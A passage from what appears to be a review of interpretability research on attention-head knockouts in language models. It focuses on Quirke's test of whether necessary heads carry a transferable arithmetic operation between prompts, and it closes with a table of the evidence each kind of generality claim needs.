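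To support a claim of generality, a knockout study must at least show that heads serve the same function in each model. Researchers have to search each model afresh and show that removing the heads they find produces the same pattern of damage. Nguyen and colleagues did this in four models. Pinier and colleagues did it in 17, and in every one, removing heads with large patching effects did more damage than removing random heads. But 16 of the 17 belong to the Llama and Qwen families or derive from them, so they provide less independent evidence than 17 unrelated models would. Testing one model from each of several families would provide better evidence of generality than testing several sizes of model from one family.

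### Same heads, different signals

Attention heads that matter in several formats can produce different outputs in each. Opiełka and colleagues examined the three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format. For a given relation, such as opposites, these heads' outputs on open questions were nearly orthogonal to their outputs on multiple-choice questions.

Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with the word "salty", then added outputs that the most important heads had produced on other prompts. Outputs from open questions in English about opposites raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. Outputs from multiple-choice questions about opposites instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The answers to those questions were letters in brackets, so the heads' output seems to combine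 the relation with the answer's format.

The same head can also receive different information in different prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced what makes each head attend to a particular word when models complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. In GPT-2 small, these signals depended heavily on the order of the names. Across four languages, the models reused many of the same heads, but those heads often received signals specific to one language.

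In all these cases, a knockout would show that the heads matter in both conditions. To find out whether the heads do the same thing in both, researchers have to examine their outputs or move those outputs from one prompt to another.

### Quirke's knockout screen

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether heads that knockout shows to be necessary also carry a computation that can be transferred between prompts. The study covers three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. It uses 25 questions of each of six kinds: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates, clock times and factual recall.

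Quirke zeroed each head at every token and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. The unit is the nat, and a fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. A head's selectivity is:

$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

Here $\Delta_f(h)$ is the damage to questions of kind $f$ when head $h$ is missing. Like $S_{\text{worst}}$, this measure counts only the worst-hit control. Quirke then removed the five highest-ranked heads together.

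Across three models and six kinds of question, Quirke judged the damage to be cleanly selective in 13 of the 18 pairs. In two others it was selective but also affected other tasks more broadly, and the remaining three failed the test. In one of those failures, removing Mistral's arithmetic heads did 0.951 nats of damage on arithmetic and 0.953 on another kind of question.

The distinction between "clean" and "broad" isn't entirely consistent. Llama's date heads count as clean, with damage of 1.206 on dates and 0.721 on the worst-hit control, while Mistral's number-property heads count as broad, with damage of 0.543 on the target and 0.240 on the worst-hit control. If "clean" meant that no control lost more than half as much as the target, 12 pairs would qualify. Most of the heads would count as clean under either rule.

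No head appears in two of the sets chosen for the same model. The ranking partly guarantees this, because a head that harms two kinds of question equally has a selectivity of zero. The lack of overlap is therefore weaker evidence of separate circuits for separate tasks than it seems.

### A head that was selective on only one measure

Whether a head counts as selective can depend on the measure. In Qwen, one head was responsible for most of the damage to arithmetic. Removing it worsened performance on arithmetic questions by 0.258 nats, and its selectivity was 0.170. Quirke then had the model write its answers to 120 arithmetic questions and counted how many changed from right to wrong. Eleven did, a share of 0.092. The share was 0.100 on the worst-affected control, which was mostly questions about clock times, so by this measure the head wasn't selective for arithmetic.

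The paper attributes these two figures to the single head in one place and to the top five heads in another. In its summary of written answers, knocking out the top five lowers the arithmetic score by 0.100 and the worst-affected control by 0.175, so neither pair of figures shows selective damage.

The measures can disagree because a loss of confidence doesn't always change the answer. A fall of 0.258 nats multiplies a probability by about 0.77. If the right answer to a sum starts at 0.90, it drops to about 0.70 and is still the most likely answer. If the right answer to a question about time starts at 0.40 and the next most likely answer is at 0.35, a smaller fall is enough to change the answer. The model can therefore lose more correct answers on the control questions even though removing the head affects their probabilities less.

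The five heads for number properties in Llama stayed selective when damage was measured by wrong answers. When Quirke removed them, the share of wrong answers rose by 0.075 on the target and by at most 0.025 on the controls. Researchers should report this measure, which shows whether users would notice the damage, along with the change in the model's preferences, which shows how strongly the heads affect them.

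### Moving an operation between prompts

Quirke distinguishes four kinds of evidence about a head:

- **Necessity.** Removing the head harms the task.
- **Decodability.** A simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
- **Repair.** After a knockout, putting back the head's own output from the same prompt undoes the damage.
- **Cross-prompt transfer.** Moving the head's output into a different prompt makes the model carry out the operation from the original prompt.

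Qwen's heads for clock times looked like good candidates for all four. Removing the top five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on questions about time and by at most 0.486 nats on any other kind. On average, the probability of the right answer fell to about 15% of its original value on questions about time and 62% on the most affected control.

The lead head is in the first layer. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. The head therefore has most of its effect while the model processes the question, which is when we would expect the model to select addition or subtraction.

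To test this, Quirke moved the head's output between matched prompts. Suppose the source prompt asks what time it is two hours after 5:00 and the target prompt asks about two hours before 5:00. If the head carries the instruction to add, moving its output from the source to the target should push the model's answer from 3:00 towards 7:00. The log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209 nats. It also rose by 1.489 nats relative to that of the target's correct answer, which on its own would look like a successful transfer.

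The control used a source prompt with the same operation as the target but different surface details. If the head carried only the operation, the output should have changed little. Instead, the log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.338 nats, slightly more than in the real test. The probabilities of impossible and wrongly formatted answers also rose. Quirke concludes that the head carries broad information about the source prompt and not the operation of adding.

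Other heads that passed the repair test also failed to transfer an operation:

| Model and task | Share of damage repaired from the prompt | Change in the source answer | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.82 | +1.209 | Rose by more |
| Llama, number properties | 1.00 | +0.001 | About zero |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 1.04 | −0.015 | About zero |
| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 | Not needed |
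| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.95 | +0.126 | Similar movement |

For three of these heads, restoring the head's own output fully repaired the damage, but substituting its output from another prompt had almost no effect. A large constant in the head's output could explain this. Zeroing would remove the constant, restoring the head's own output would bring it back, and output from another prompt would contain the same constant and so change nothing. Quirke removed heads only by zeroing, so mean ablation would be a useful check.

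The classifiers identified the kind of question from the selected heads with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93, but random heads from the same layers separated the kinds of question at least as well. These results therefore don't support the idea that the selected heads store an operation. The information is available in many places, and its presence in a head doesn't show that the model uses it from there.

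### Limits of the negative result

A failed transfer is evidence against a portable operation only if the method would have detected one. Quirke ran two checks of this. The first used a function vector, which is a combined output of several heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had proposed that such a vector carries a task demonstrated by examples. Adding one to a Qwen prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800, but adding the same vector never worked when the prompt asked for the opposite task. The failed transfers all involved prompts that already specified an operation, so this check doesn't show that the method works on such prompts.

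For the second check, Quirke trained a two-layer model to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model developed a compact internal state that specified the operation. Changing that state raised the rate of switching to the other operation from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random change. This shows that an explicit operation can be overridden in principle. However, the state was in the residual stream of a toy model, so the result is weak evidence about single heads in a 7-billion-parameter model.

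Quirke lists several other limits. Only about eight of the 15 pairs of model and computation were tested with the full set of transfer controls, and the transfer results lack complete error bars. The prompts follow fixed templates, and none of the models is large or specialised in reasoning. The operation could also be stored in MLPs, in the residual stream or across a group of heads that Quirke didn't move together.

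A follow-up with longer calculations, such as $(a \pm b) \times c$, did look at the residual stream. It found a direction that clearly separated adding from subtracting, but using that direction to switch Qwen's answer failed in all 32 attempts from adding to subtracting and all 32 in reverse. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate each way extends up to 10.9%, so that direction is unlikely to have a large effect. The equivalent test in Llama failed its validity checks before it began.

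The study therefore shows that heads can be necessary, readable and repairable without any sign that they carry a reusable "add" or "subtract" state, though these models may still have one. Even a successful transfer between two prompts would support the fifth claim only for similar prompts, so researchers would have to repeat the test across all the formats and tasks they want the claim to cover.

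### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The heads matter on other datasets | A larger loss than from comparison heads on a benchmark not used to find them | A loss on new puzzles from the same generator |
| They matter in other prompt formats | Similar losses on the same questions in different formats | Losses on several benchmarks rewritten in one notation |
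| They matter for other kinds of reasoning | Losses on several kinds of reasoning, while lookup and long factual answers survive | A loss on a second reasoning task, with only MMLU as a control |
| Other models have heads like them | The same pattern of damage after a fresh search in models from several families | Heads at a similar depth, or results from several versions of one model |
| They carry out the same computation each time | Moving their output between varied prompts switches the operation, and matched controls don't | Any knockout, a classifier that can read the task, or repair within the same prompt |
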